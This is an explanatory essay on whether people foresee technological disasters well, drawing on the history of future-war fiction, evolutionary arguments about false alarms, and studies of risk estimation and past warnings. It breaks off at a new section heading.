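# Are people good at foreseeing the worst that technology can do?

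## What would it mean to be good at foreseeing technological disaster?

A technological disaster is large-scale harm caused by a machine, a weapon, an industrial process or another human invention, whether through accident, misuse or normal operation. For about two hundred years, people have tried to describe such disasters in advance in novels, plays, parliamentary speeches, scientific papers and films. Some of what they described happened, but much of it did not, and opinions of their record differ widely.

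One common view is that people have always predicted doom and have always been wrong. The philosopher Neil Levy opens *Dreaming of the End of the World* with this view before examining it. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, defends a version of it in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). He lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as things people expected to end civilisation, notes that civilisation is still here, and concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply.

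The opposite view is that somebody foresaw each of the great dangers and nobody listened. Ivan Bloch is a good example. He spent some nine years studying every war since 1870, and he argued in the six volumes of *The Future of War* that a great European war would end in catastrophe for every existing political order. Most people expected a short war with modest losses, according to the literary historian I. F. Clarke in *Future-War Fiction* (1997). But the complaint about ignored warnings also has a long history in fiction, where a writer who has decided that a disaster happened can easily find plenty of warnings for it. George Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) describes a German conquest of England that never took place, and its old narrator laments that the English had "plenty of warnings, if we had only made use of them".

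Both views are too vague to test as they stand. Bloch, for example, could count as a prophet or a failed forecaster, depending on which of his judgements we assess. He came fairly close on the size of the harm, since four empires fell during or soon after the war of 1914 to 1918. But he also wrote that a great war had become impossible, and on a literal reading he was wrong.

### Four abilities

When a new dam is being built two miles above a town in a valley, someone has to imagine how it could harm the town, for example by bursting, overflowing in a wet spring, or drying up the wells downstream. A child can do this about as well as an engineer. Judging the probability is harder, for example whether the chance of a burst in the next fifty years is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The townspeople also have to judge size and timing: whether the water would reach the church steps or the church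 roof, and whether to expect it next April or in sixty years, when the concrete has aged. Then they have to act on these judgments, perhaps by widening the spillway, moving the school uphill, or deciding for good reasons to leave things alone.

People can be good at picturing a disaster, estimating its likelihood or acting on a warning, and still be bad at the others. A preacher who describes the flood every Sunday may describe it accurately without knowing how likely it is. Even when an engineer estimates the likelihood correctly, the council may ignore the report.

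Much of the argument about past forecasts comes from confusing predictions with warnings. A *prediction* is a claim about what will happen, all things considered, including how people will respond, while a *warning* is a claim about what will happen unless someone acts. For example, an inspector who finds a crack in a dam can warn that the dam will burst if the crack isn't repaired, and also predict that it will hold because she trusts the company to repair it. A *worst-case scenario* describes the most harmful outcome that anyone thinks possible, which here might be the dam bursting at night with the reservoir full. It may or may not come with a probability.

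Suppose that ten years pass and the dam is still there. Perhaps there never was a crack, and the inspector's warning was a *false alarm*, a warning of a danger that didn't exist. Perhaps there was a crack and the company repaired it, so the warning was correct and it worked. Or perhaps the crack was real, nobody repaired it, and the dam held only because the winters were dry. That is a *missed danger*, a real danger that nobody warned of or that nobody acted on when warned, and it counts as one even though no one drowned. The three cases look the same to the townspeople, and anyone who says that doom never comes is treating them as the same.

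A probability can be checked against the *base rate*, which is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. If 4 of 400 dams of this design failed within twenty years, the base rate is 1 per cent. The base rate depends on the class chosen, called the *reference class*. If 30 of those dams stood on soft clay, as this one does, and 3 of the 4 failures were among them, the rate for dams on clay is 10 per cent. A set of probabilities can also be checked for *calibration*, which is how well they match how often the events happen. An engineer who gives each of 500 dams a 2 per cent chance of failing is well calibrated if about ten of them fail.

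The survival of a single dam is weak evidence about who judged its risk better. Suppose one engineer gave it a 2 per cent chance of failing and another gave it 30 per cent. Survival was 98 per cent likely on the first estimate and 70 per cent likely on the second, so it favours the first engineer by a factor of only 1.4. Predictions of the end of civilisation are harder to judge, because there is no large set of cases to check them against and nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction that everyone will die. Anyone alive to look back will find that all such predictions failed, whatever the odds were. Anyone can check forecasts of a famine or a flooded city by a given year, so this does not excuse the people who made them.

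Landau-Taylor grants part of this. He says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and that the failure of the activists' vivid scenarios may have little bearing on the more careful case behind them. His main complaint also makes more sense if we separate the four abilities. He argues that in every popular apocalypse, someone jumps from the claim that a disaster is possible in principle to the claim that it will happen soon. That person has identified a kind of harm and then, without evidence, drawn conclusions about its probability and timing.

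### Imagined catastrophes before 1914

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) was part of a burst of fiction about the future in the first twenty years of the nineteenth century, which Clarke (1997) describes in *Before and After The Battle of Dorking*. Most of the harm in the novel is private. Frankenstein, a young scientist, makes a living creature and abandons it, and it takes revenge on his family and friends. But he also destroys the companion he is making for the creature, partly because he fears that the pair's descendants would threaten the human species.

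Samuel Butler wrote directly about a threat of that size in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines*, which The Press printed in June 1863 under the name "Cellarius", applies the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler reasoned that machines descend from earlier machines as animals do from earlier animals, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. The watch, for example, came from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He argued that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them. Yet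 in the last lines he called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

The letter is half a joke. It is impressively imaginative but much weaker as a forecast. Butler treated the outcome as certain and its date as "simply a question of time", so no later event could contradict him. The only action he proposed was one he expected readers to find impossible.

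The "coal question" of the same period rested on a simpler argument. Coal was the only industrial source of power and the supply was finite, so industrial civilisation would end when it ran out. Landau-Taylor thinks the reasoning was sound given its assumptions, since a society that ran out of coal in the 1860s would have had no other power source. He finds that intellectuals knew the idea well but the public hardly noticed it.

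The public did notice stories about the next war. Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* appeared in *Blackwood's Magazine* in May 1871, a few months after the Prussian victories over France. Chesney, an army engineer, had offered it to the publisher to show the need to reorganise the army, so it was a warning in the strict sense. It caused enough alarm that the prime minister, William Gladstone, spoke out against its "alarmism". Clarke estimates that about four hundred such stories appeared in English, French and German between 1871 and 1914. The best-known of the later ones, William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910*, was serialised in the *Daily Mail* in 1906 and sold more than a million copies as a book.

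### Did mass fear begin only after the First World War?

Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay also claims that popular fear of technology destroying civilisation appeared right after the First World War and at once dominated public debate. The steam engine had not provoked it, nor had the trains and electric lights that changed city life from the 1860s. If so, the habit of expecting a technological apocalypse is about a century old and has a particular cause, so it can't be a fixed trait of human beings or even of industrial societies.

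Butler and H. G. Wells had both imagined such an end before 1914, so the claim cannot mean that nobody had. Wells's novel *The War in the Air* (1908) goes from the bombing of New York to the collapse of all human society. The public also feared new machines before the war. In late 1912 and early 1913, people all over Britain reported nonexistent airships in the night sky, and most took them for German Zeppelins on reconnaissance. Holman's *The Phantom Airship Panic of 1913* (2016) shows how conservative newspapers and patriotic leagues used the sightings to demand a much larger British air force.

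But these people feared defeat. They worried about invasion, espionage and the loss of naval superiority, and Holman finds little understanding that Germany would use its Zeppelins to bomb cities. The fiction follows the same pattern. About two-thirds of the future-war stories kept close to the military and political facts of the day, by Clarke's reckoning, and most argued for a bigger army or more ships. In *The Great War of 189-* (1891), which a team of naval and military experts wrote for a magazine, most of the battles last a day and the war is over by Christmas.

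Writers who imagined terrible weapons often hoped these weapons would bring peace. Benjamin Franklin, watching the first balloons, thought that air power might convince kings of the folly of war. In 1892 Charles Richet, later a Nobel laureate in medicine, wrote that improved armaments would eventually make war impossible. In *The World Set Free* (1914), which introduced the term "atomic bomb", H. G. Wells had the bombs lead to world peace.

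So the claim holds in a narrow form. Before 1914 many people feared new weapons in enemy hands, and a few writers imagined the end of civilisation, but there is little sign that the wider public expected it. Landau-Taylor is more confident about the years after 1918 than his evidence warrants. He quotes a historian of mining, a novelist and several politicians, among them Stanley Baldwin on the bombing of cities. These were educated men with a platform, like Bloch and Wells before the war, and nobody polled the public in either period. His better evidence is that governments founded the League of Nations and signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships, although a government may also limit warships to save money.

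The fiction of those years was darker. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and wipe out humanity, whereas Butler's machines had kept people as well-treated livestock. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), poison gas kills the whole population of Europe. People elsewhere form a world state, which falls apart when the coal runs out.

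### The bomb and the disaster film

As Landau-Taylor describes it, people after 1918 expected that some unknown future weapon might destroy civilisation at some unknown date, but after Hiroshima in 1945 they had the atomic bomb in mind and expected the destruction within their own lifetimes. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its new Doomsday Clock at seven minutes to midnight. That figure is neither a probability nor a date, so nobody can check its calibration. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard drew attention to the cobalt bomb, a design meant to spread fallout that would stay lethal for years. Nobody built one, but the fear that a war would poison the whole Earth lasted another decade or two.

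Filmmakers took up the subject at once. Victoria O'Donnell, in *Science Fiction Films and Cold War Anxiety*, cites an estimate of five hundred science fiction features and shorts between 1948 and 1962. Many expressed fears of nuclear war or Communist invasion through mutants and mind-controlling aliens.

In "The Imagination of Disaster" (*Commentary*, 1965), the critic Susan Sontag asked what such films did for their audiences. She thought that her contemporaries lived under two threats, "unremitting banality and inconceivable terror" (quoted in Slate, 2013), and that fantasy helped with both. It relieved the boredom by taking people into dangers that end happily at the last minute, and it hardened them to the terror by making it feel normal. Later in the essay, she called the imagery of disaster "above all the emblem of an inadequate response" (reprinted in The Other Journal, 2010). She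 did not hold this against the films in particular, since she thought that most people's responses were just as inadequate.

If Sontag was right, practice at imagining a kind of harm can make people worse at acting on it, and a society with hundreds of films about atomic disaster may be less ready for one than a society with no such films. But she inferred the films' effect on audiences from their plots and images, and a viewer who joined a disarmament march after seeing one would have been evidence against her view.

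It is also unclear how much of the audience believed any of it. Levy suggests two tests of whether people believe a story of doom or merely enjoy it: the quality of the evidence that satisfies them, and what they do afterwards. He cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven worldwide said the end of the world was near, and 8 per cent said it would come that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans in the belief that they would never have to repay them. Even among the Millerites, a religious movement whose thousands of followers awaited the end of the world, he finds only a few, largely anecdotal reports of people abandoning their businesses. Climate scientists meet both tests, since they hold their evidence to a high standard under hostile scrutiny, and some have decided not to have children. Levy thinks it is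 too early to say the same of the experts who estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

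## Why do disasters come to mind so easily, and do people overestimate them?

Disasters come to mind easily partly because they happen at a particular time and place. Almost anyone can picture a dam bursting one night and flooding a valley, but the same dam may supply electricity for sixty years without producing a memorable scene. Biologists and psychologists have added another explanation: over human history, people who ignored a real danger usually suffered far more harm than people who ran from an imaginary one.

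### The smoke-detector principle

In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), the physician Randolph Nesse works through these losses for an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. The noise is too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. Let C be the loss from running away, L the loss from being attacked after staying, and p the probability that the noise comes from a lion. The impala loses C by running, whether or not there is a lion. If it stays, it loses nothing if there is no lion and L if there is one, so its average loss is p × L. The impala should therefore run whenever p × L > C, which means whenever p is greater than C/L.

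Nesse puts the energy used in running at 300 kilocalories and the damage from an attack at 300,000, so running is worthwhile when the chance of a lion is above 0.1 per cent. Suppose the impala runs from a thousand noises, each with exactly that chance of being a lion. On average, one is a lion and 999 are harmless. The thousand flights use 300,000 kilocalories and the one escape saves 300,000, so the impala breaks even. If each noise had a 0.2 per cent chance of being a lion, an average of 998 of the thousand alarms would still be false, but the impala would use 300,000 kilocalories to save 600,000.

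Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle, because people accept a detector that goes off over burnt toast so that it will warn them of a real fire. The figure of 999 in 1,000 holds only for noises right at the threshold. An impala also runs from noises that are very probably lions, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all the times it runs.

A smoke alarm can be worth keeping even if most of its alarms are false. Nesse (2018) gives a medical parallel in *The smoke detector principle*. Doctors can often suppress a cough safely, because the body tends to cough more than it needs to, but suppressing it too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia. Similarly, even if people had always predicted doom and always been wrong, that alone would not show that their warnings were a mistake. To judge that, we would also need to know how much trouble the warnings caused and what they were meant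 to guard against.

The principle does not justify every alarm, however. Nesse's simple rule assumes that running gives complete protection. If running prevented only half of the harm, the benefit would fall to 500 and the threshold would double to 0.2 per cent. The precaution also has to do little harm itself. Getting out of bed to check the kitchen is a minor inconvenience, whereas Samuel Butler's proposal to destroy every machine would have meant losing most of what industrial society produced. If a precaution does a tenth as much harm as it prevents, the threshold is 10 per cent, and someone who proposes it needs a much better argument.

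Nesse's rule also has a problem if someone puts no upper limit on L, because C/L then falls to zero and any danger passes the threshold, however far-fetched. Nesse compares the rule to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God.

### Cautious behaviour and exaggerated beliefs

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extended this reasoning from reflexes to judgements. They note that nobody can minimise false alarms and misses at once, since a smoke detector that misses fewer fires will also go off more often when there is no fire. Scientists usually accept more misses in their statistical tests, because they think a false discovery is worse than a missed one. Haselton and Buss argue that where one error was consistently more harmful over evolutionary history, natural selection should have biased the mind towards making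 the other. Johnson and colleagues (2013) point out that the conditions for such a bias are common, because people rarely know a probability exactly and two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), apply the theory to a wide range of biases, from judgements of when an approaching object will hit to expectations about future social outcomes.

Haselton and Buss's experiments from 2000 were about courtship. In one, 217 students rated how much men avoid commitment on a scale from 1 to 7. Women rated men 4.5 on average, and men rated other men 4.0. The researchers interpreted the gap as a bias that once protected women from being abandoned with a child, although the men may also have rated their own sex too generously. Under either explanation, the study is indirect evidence about how people judge technologies such as dams or bombs.

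In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) raise a more basic objection. They argue that a person can behave very cautiously without believing anything false. Their example is the actor George Clooney in a bar. Suppose a missed romance would be so much worse for him than a slap that he approaches any woman who has at least a 1 per cent chance of being interested. If he knows that 2 per cent of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98 per cent of the time, even though he is right about the odds. An impala that bolts at every rustle may likewise be right about how rare lions are.

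McKay and Efferson also show how quickly the threshold for taking a precaution falls as the possible loss grows relative to the precaution's cost. When the loss is twice the cost, the danger has to be 50 per cent likely for the precaution to be worth taking. When the loss is ten times the cost, 10 per cent is enough. Raising the loss to a thousand times the cost lowers the threshold by less than ten more percentage points, so even a modest difference between the two can justify acting against something that probably won't happen.

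In their model, people may become more cautious because they think the danger is more probable, because they think the loss is larger compared with the burden of the precaution, or because they are more confident that the two are unequal at all. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell which. Landau-Taylor complains that people jump from thinking a disaster is possible to thinking it will happen soon. Someone who demands precautions may have made that jump, or may think the disaster is unlikely but very bad. The smoke-detector principle explains why people should attend to dangers and act on them early, but we would need their estimates to know whether they also overestimate the probability.

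### Why warnings find believers and readers

Most people learn about dangerous technology from others, so they have to decide whom to believe. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, apply the argument that some mistakes do more harm than others to this decision. If a traveller hears that a berry is poisonous, she misses a snack by believing a false warning but may die by doubting a true one. If she hears that the berry is delicious, neither mistake is generally worse than the other. Fessler and colleagues conclude that natural selection should have made people readier to believe claims about hazards than claims about benefits.

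People can't avoid the problem by checking everything for themselves. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* (2018), which builds on the same theory, points out that much useful cultural knowledge works for reasons that learners, and sometimes even experts, can't see. People who rejected all unexplained advice would lose a great deal, but following all of it would make them easy to exploit. Giving warnings extra trust is a reasonable compromise when a false warning does little damage. It works badly when the false warning is about a vaccine, because people who believe it lose the protection.

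Bad news also attracts readers. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 randomised trials from the website Upworthy, with about 105,000 versions of news stories and some 5.7 million clicks. They found that negative wording increased the number of people who opened a story. Because readers were randomly assigned to versions, the effect cannot be explained by negative words appearing in stories about more important events. A click shows interest, but the reader may not believe the story.

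Readers add to the effect when they share articles. According to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), users are more likely to post links to negative articles than to others. About half of US adults get news from social media at least sometimes, so this skewed selection reaches many people who never visit the original site. The extra sharing also gives journalists a reason to write more negative articles. People who follow the news therefore hear about more disasters than they would in a random sample of events.

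### Forty-one causes of death

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the *availability heuristic*. It often works, since common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It should fail when something other than frequency, such as heavy press coverage or a gruesome detail, makes an event memorable. Detail can also mislead by making a story seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely.

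Causes of death are a good test of people's estimates because governments count the deaths from each. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues chose 41 causes, ranging from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to all diseases combined. They first showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American, and how many times more likely. The students were right about which was more likely 71 per cent of the time, and the League members 77 per cent.

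The students generally did well when one cause of death was at least twice as common as the other, but some of their mistakes were enormous. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, yet only one student in five knew that strokes killed more. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about twenty times as many as tornadoes.

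In another experiment, 74 people estimated the number of deaths per year from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, Lichtenstein and colleagues told some of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and others that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows some average estimates from the group told about car accidents, using geometric means to limit the influence of a few wild guesses. The last column divides each average by the estimate that the group's overall pattern would predict for a cause with that actual death toll.

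| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by the overall pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 1.97 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found two biases in these answers. People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, with the switch at around 800 deaths a year in this group. They also gave higher estimates for some causes than for others that were equally common. Their estimates were relatively high for floods, tornadoes, homicide, cancer and accidents, and relatively low for diabetes, stroke, asthma and heart disease. The researchers noticed that the causes with high estimates were sensational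 and that most of the others were undramatic.

People guessed fewer than half of the actual homicides. Homicide counts as overestimated in this result only because they underestimated other causes of similar frequency by even more. The people who were given the number of deaths from car accidents as a reference also gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than those who were given the much smaller number for electrocution. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how people rank dangers than of how many deaths they think each one causes.

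### Why the rarest dangers look too common

Ignorance can explain the flattening, even without fear. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about botulism has to estimate how many people it kills each year. She knows that the causes on the list range from a handful of deaths to hundreds of thousands, so she sensibly guesses a few hundred. But botulism kills two people a year, so almost any wrong guess would be too high. At the other end of the list, someone who vaguely knows that heart disease is common will tend to guess too low, because she keeps her estimate closer to more ordinary numbers.

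This is a case of *regression to the mean*. When two sets of numbers match imperfectly, the extreme cases in one set tend to be less extreme in the other. Suppose people's guesses and the true figures are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. If a researcher picks causes whose true frequencies are two standard deviations above the mean, the guesses for them will average only 1.4 above it, so people will seem to underestimate common causes. If the researcher instead picks causes whose guesses are two standard deviations above the mean, their true frequencies will average only 1.4 above it, so people will seem to overestimate them. The same guesses look biased in opposite directions depending on how the researcher sorted the causes.

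Lichtenstein and colleagues also ran the paired test with English words and with occupations, and the results fit this explanation. The correlation between the students' judgements and the truth was 0.69 for causes of death, 0.81 for occupations and 0.90 for words. For causes of death, people began to underestimate the differences once one cause was more than about 50 times as common as the other. For occupations this happened only at about 1,000 times, and for words it didn't happen. People read and hear words every day, so they have much more experience to base their judgements on.

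If the flattening happens because people know little about the dangers, it should affect dull dangers as well as exciting ones. Few people would call measles sensational, yet the average estimate was 331 American deaths a year when the true number was about five. The same should apply to rare technological accidents. Someone estimating a one-in-a-million chance will probably guess too high, because there is so little room below the true number.

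### Does the news distort people's estimates?

The high estimates for dramatic causes need a different explanation, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected press coverage. They counted the deaths that a local newspaper in Oregon reported over 184 days in 1975. It reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. It mentioned no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. The number of deaths reported from each cause predicted which causes people would overestimate relative to the overall pattern better than any other single measure the researchers tried.

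For more than forty years, textbooks and popular books repeated the conclusion that the news makes people overestimate dramatic dangers. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) noticed that the original researchers had never statistically tested the difference between dramatic and undramatic causes. He searched 816 articles that cited their study and found two that had collected both estimates and media coverage for the same causes, one with 45 people in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland. He then analysed all three data sets in the same way.

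Pachur classed 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, following the descriptions in the original research. As a check, he asked 250 people to rate how dramatic each cause was, and their ratings largely matched the classification. He then ranked the causes by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. He counted a cause such as homicide as overrepresented in the media if it ranked higher by coverage than by deaths, and as overestimated if it ranked higher by people's estimates than by deaths.

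Dramatic causes were overrepresented in the media in all three countries. The evidence for this was very strong in the American and Swiss data. In the German data, it was very strong when Pachur used the ratings but weak when he used the two classes. But people overestimated dramatic causes only in the American data from the 1970s, where the results were about eight times as probable if drama affected the estimates as if it did not. In the German and Swiss data, the results were each between four and five times as probable if drama had no effect. With all three datasets combined, they were about seven times as probable if drama had no effect.

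The result becomes less clear when Pachur adds eight more sets of estimates from studies that had not measured media coverage. Across all eleven sets, the evidence still favours no effect, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, which he considers inconclusive. One of his two analyses finds a small tendency to overestimate the more dramatic causes. The safest reading is that people may slightly exaggerate dramatic causes of death, but without the large and reliable distortion that textbooks describe.

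Pachur's explanation is that people take account of where their examples come from. In all three studies, people also reported how many cases of each cause they knew of among their family, friends and acquaintances. These numbers predicted their estimates well, and media coverage added nothing to the prediction once he combined the studies. The Swiss participants recalled plenty of dramatic deaths from films, novels and the news, but they don't seem to have relied on them when they judged how people really die. This is still a form of the availability heuristic, but people use the examples that come to mind more selectively than Tversky and Kahneman proposed.

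Rankings can miss large overestimates, because a person who thinks that tornadoes kill seven times as many people as they do may still put them in the right place on the list. Pachur also studied estimates of frequency rather than fear, and he allows that news coverage may affect how worried people are. A poll that asks whether people are worried about a technology, as many polls about AI do, therefore doesn't measure how likely they think a disaster is.

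### Reading about a risk and living with it

Deaths from asthma or car accidents are common enough that most people know of a case. For rarer events, it matters a great deal whether people learn about them from a description or from experience. Psychologists have studied this difference using gambles, because they can set the odds exactly.

Suppose you must either lose $3 for certain or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of losing $32 and a 90 per cent chance of losing nothing. The gamble is slightly worse, because it loses $3.20 on average. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig use a 2004 experiment with this choice as an illustration in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018). Of the participants who read a description of the options, 36 per cent took the gamble. Others got no description but could draw outcomes from each option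 as often as they liked, for free, before making one choice that counted. Of these participants, 72 per cent took the gamble.

The difference also appears when the rare event is a good one. When people chose between a 10 per cent chance of winning $32 and a certain $3, 48 per cent of those who had read about the gamble took it, compared with 20 per cent of those who had learned about it by drawing from it. In both cases, the people who had learned from experience acted as if the rare event mattered less.

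The two groups chose differently, but that doesn't show which group was wrong. Most of the people who read about the $32 loss avoided it, which was the better choice on average. A third gamble had an 80 per cent chance of losing $4 and a 20 per cent chance of losing nothing, and the alternative was again a certain loss of $3. The gamble also loses $3.20 on average, so the certain loss was the better choice, yet 72 per cent of those who read the description gambled. They acted as if the 20 per cent chance of losing nothing was worth more than it was. Among those who drew outcomes for themselves, 44 per cent gambled. Psychologists conclude from patterns like this that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience. They call this difference the *description-experience gap*.

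One cause is that small samples often leave out rare outcomes. In choices between a gamble and a sure thing, the median participant drew 14 times in total, or about seven times from each option if the draws were evenly split. The chance of drawing seven times from the first gamble without seeing the $32 loss is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48 per cent, so nearly half of the participants would choose without having seen the worst outcome. Another 37 per cent would see it once and might conclude that it happens one time in seven. Averaged across participants, the samples would still show the loss at its true rate of one in ten.

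Wulff and colleagues combined 80 data sets, in which 4,400 people made 45,239 choices from experience, and compared them with 31,353 choices that 2,208 people made from descriptions. The share of people choosing an option differed between the two by an average of 9.7 percentage points, in the expected direction. The gap was 13.4 points on a second measure, based on a standard theory of how people weigh probabilities. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options were gambles, the gap almost disappeared on the first measure and was much smaller on the second.

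### Do small samples explain the whole gap?

In 36 per cent of the trials where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, at least one possible outcome never came up. Some researchers have therefore questioned whether the gap needs a psychological explanation. Someone who has never seen the $32 loss is in effect choosing between losing nothing and losing $3, and naturally chooses to lose nothing. On this view, people reason well about what they have seen, and the gap should vanish once they have seen enough.

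Several groups tested this, with mixed results. When experimenters made people draw a large fixed number of times, such as 100, gaps of about 15 to 20 points remained. In two experiments, the draws came from a set with exactly the right proportions, so nobody could get an unlucky sample, and the gaps were 19 and 23 points. But when researchers wrote descriptions that matched what other participants had actually drawn, the gaps were only 5 and 10 points. That method makes the gap look smaller than it is, because if a participant never drew the rare outcome, the matching description offers a choice between two certainties, such as $0 and $3, and everyone chooses the same way.

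Wulff and colleagues searched the choices they had collected for cases in which people happened to draw outcomes in nearly the true proportions, within a tenth of the stated probability. They found 3,681 such choices, about 9 per cent of those they searched, and the gap was still there. It also appeared in five of the six individual gambles for which they had enough data. They conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap but not the only one.

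The other causes are less clear. People may give more weight to the last few outcomes they saw, or treat a probability differently when they have to work it out for themselves. Small samples matter most for judgements about disasters, because people can't choose to observe a hundred more outcomes.

### A catastrophe that people have only read about

Since 1945 people have often watched and read about nuclear war ending civilisation, but nobody has lived through it. The gambling experiments suggest that people may give this danger too much weight if they know it from descriptions, and too little if they go by their own experience.

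The experiments fit the second group better. In the studies of description, people read an exact probability and gave it too much weight. A novel or film about nuclear war usually shows the outcome without stating a probability, so there is no figure to overweight. Pachur's findings are somewhat reassuring, because people seem able to set aside the deaths they remember from films and novels. But the people in his studies had better evidence to use, the deaths of people they knew. Nobody knows anyone who died in a war that ended civilisation, so stories are the only cases people have, and it is uncertain whether they will discount their only source.

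Experience is a poor guide to rare catastrophes because long quiet periods are likely even when the danger is real. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of fifty quiet years in a row is about 61 per cent (0.99⁵⁰). A person could easily reach the age of fifty without seeing it, and could reasonably feel that the danger had been exaggerated. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a year, there is about a 37 per cent chance that even a thousand years would pass without the catastrophe.

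Asking other people doesn't help much either. In laboratory experiments, each participant draws a separate sample, so combining a hundred samples would give a researcher a good estimate of the true odds. But everyone has lived through the same years without a worldwide catastrophe. Asking eight billion people whether there has been a nuclear war since 1945 would tell us no more than asking one well-informed historian.

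People may therefore disagree about a technology partly because they learned about it in different ways. An engineer who has run a plant for twenty years without an accident will tend to underestimate the chance of a rare failure, while someone who knows the plant only from reading about how it could explode may overestimate it.

We have no good reason to assume that people generally overestimate catastrophes because they imagine them easily. They probably do overestimate very rare events, dramatic or dull, when they have to give a number. They may also ignore the same events in daily life, when nothing has gone wrong for years. Even someone with an accurate estimate has to weigh the drawbacks of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. To find out whether warnings about technology tend to be exaggerated, we have to look at warnings old enough that any real danger would have appeared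 by now.

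## How often have warnings about technology proved right?

A fair test of old warnings needs a list of cases chosen without regard to how they turned out. Otherwise people will pick the cases that support their own view. Researchers have made two systematic counts, though neither fully meets this standard. The results appear at first to disagree, since one count found 13 false alarms in 31 cases and the other found 4 in 88.

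### Thirty-one public alarms

In 1977 Edward Lawless published a collection of cases in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. His team had found more than 200 such cases since the Second World War and picked 45 to study in detail. Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist, re-examined 31 of Lawless's cases, all from 1948 to 1971, for his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He wanted old cases because scientists had learned a good deal about many of the hazards since Lawless wrote. The hazards included thalidomide, DDT, asbestos, X-rays, oral contraceptives and the storage of radioactive waste, according to RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), the notice for a seminar Mazur gave on the book.

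Mazur judged that 18 of the 31 warnings were valid, meaning that there was a real threat to health. The journalist J. W. Anderson gives these figures in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in Resources. That is 58 per cent, but the figure is rough because there were so few cases. If they were a random sample of all such warnings, the real share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 74 per cent.

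Even 41 per cent is high by the standard of Nesse's smoke detector, which is worth keeping though most of its alarms are false. For a government in 1960 that could not tell the true warnings from the false ones, a precaution that gave full protection would have been worth taking, on average, if it did less than about half as much harm as the danger it guarded against.

But Mazur thought that people could often tell true warnings from false ones, usually from the start. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups, so fewer than half of the latter can have been right. Warnings were also more likely to be true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. One possible reason is that after a big scare, journalists look for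 the next one and accept weaker evidence for it.

The amount and tone of the coverage were unrelated to whether a warning was valid. Warnings that journalists or their sources had worked hard to publicise were as likely to be valid as those that got routine treatment. This makes sense if, as the experiments with headlines suggest, negative stories attract readers whether or not they are true.

Mazur found these marks by looking for patterns in the same 31 cases, so some of the fit may be luck, and they need testing on new cases. They also fail for one of the most influential warnings on the list, Rachel Carson's attack on DDT and other pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962). They would have given people at the time two reasons to doubt her. She had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers remembered two recent scares, a false one about weedkiller on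 cranberries and a true one about thalidomide.

### Eighty-eight complaints about needless regulation

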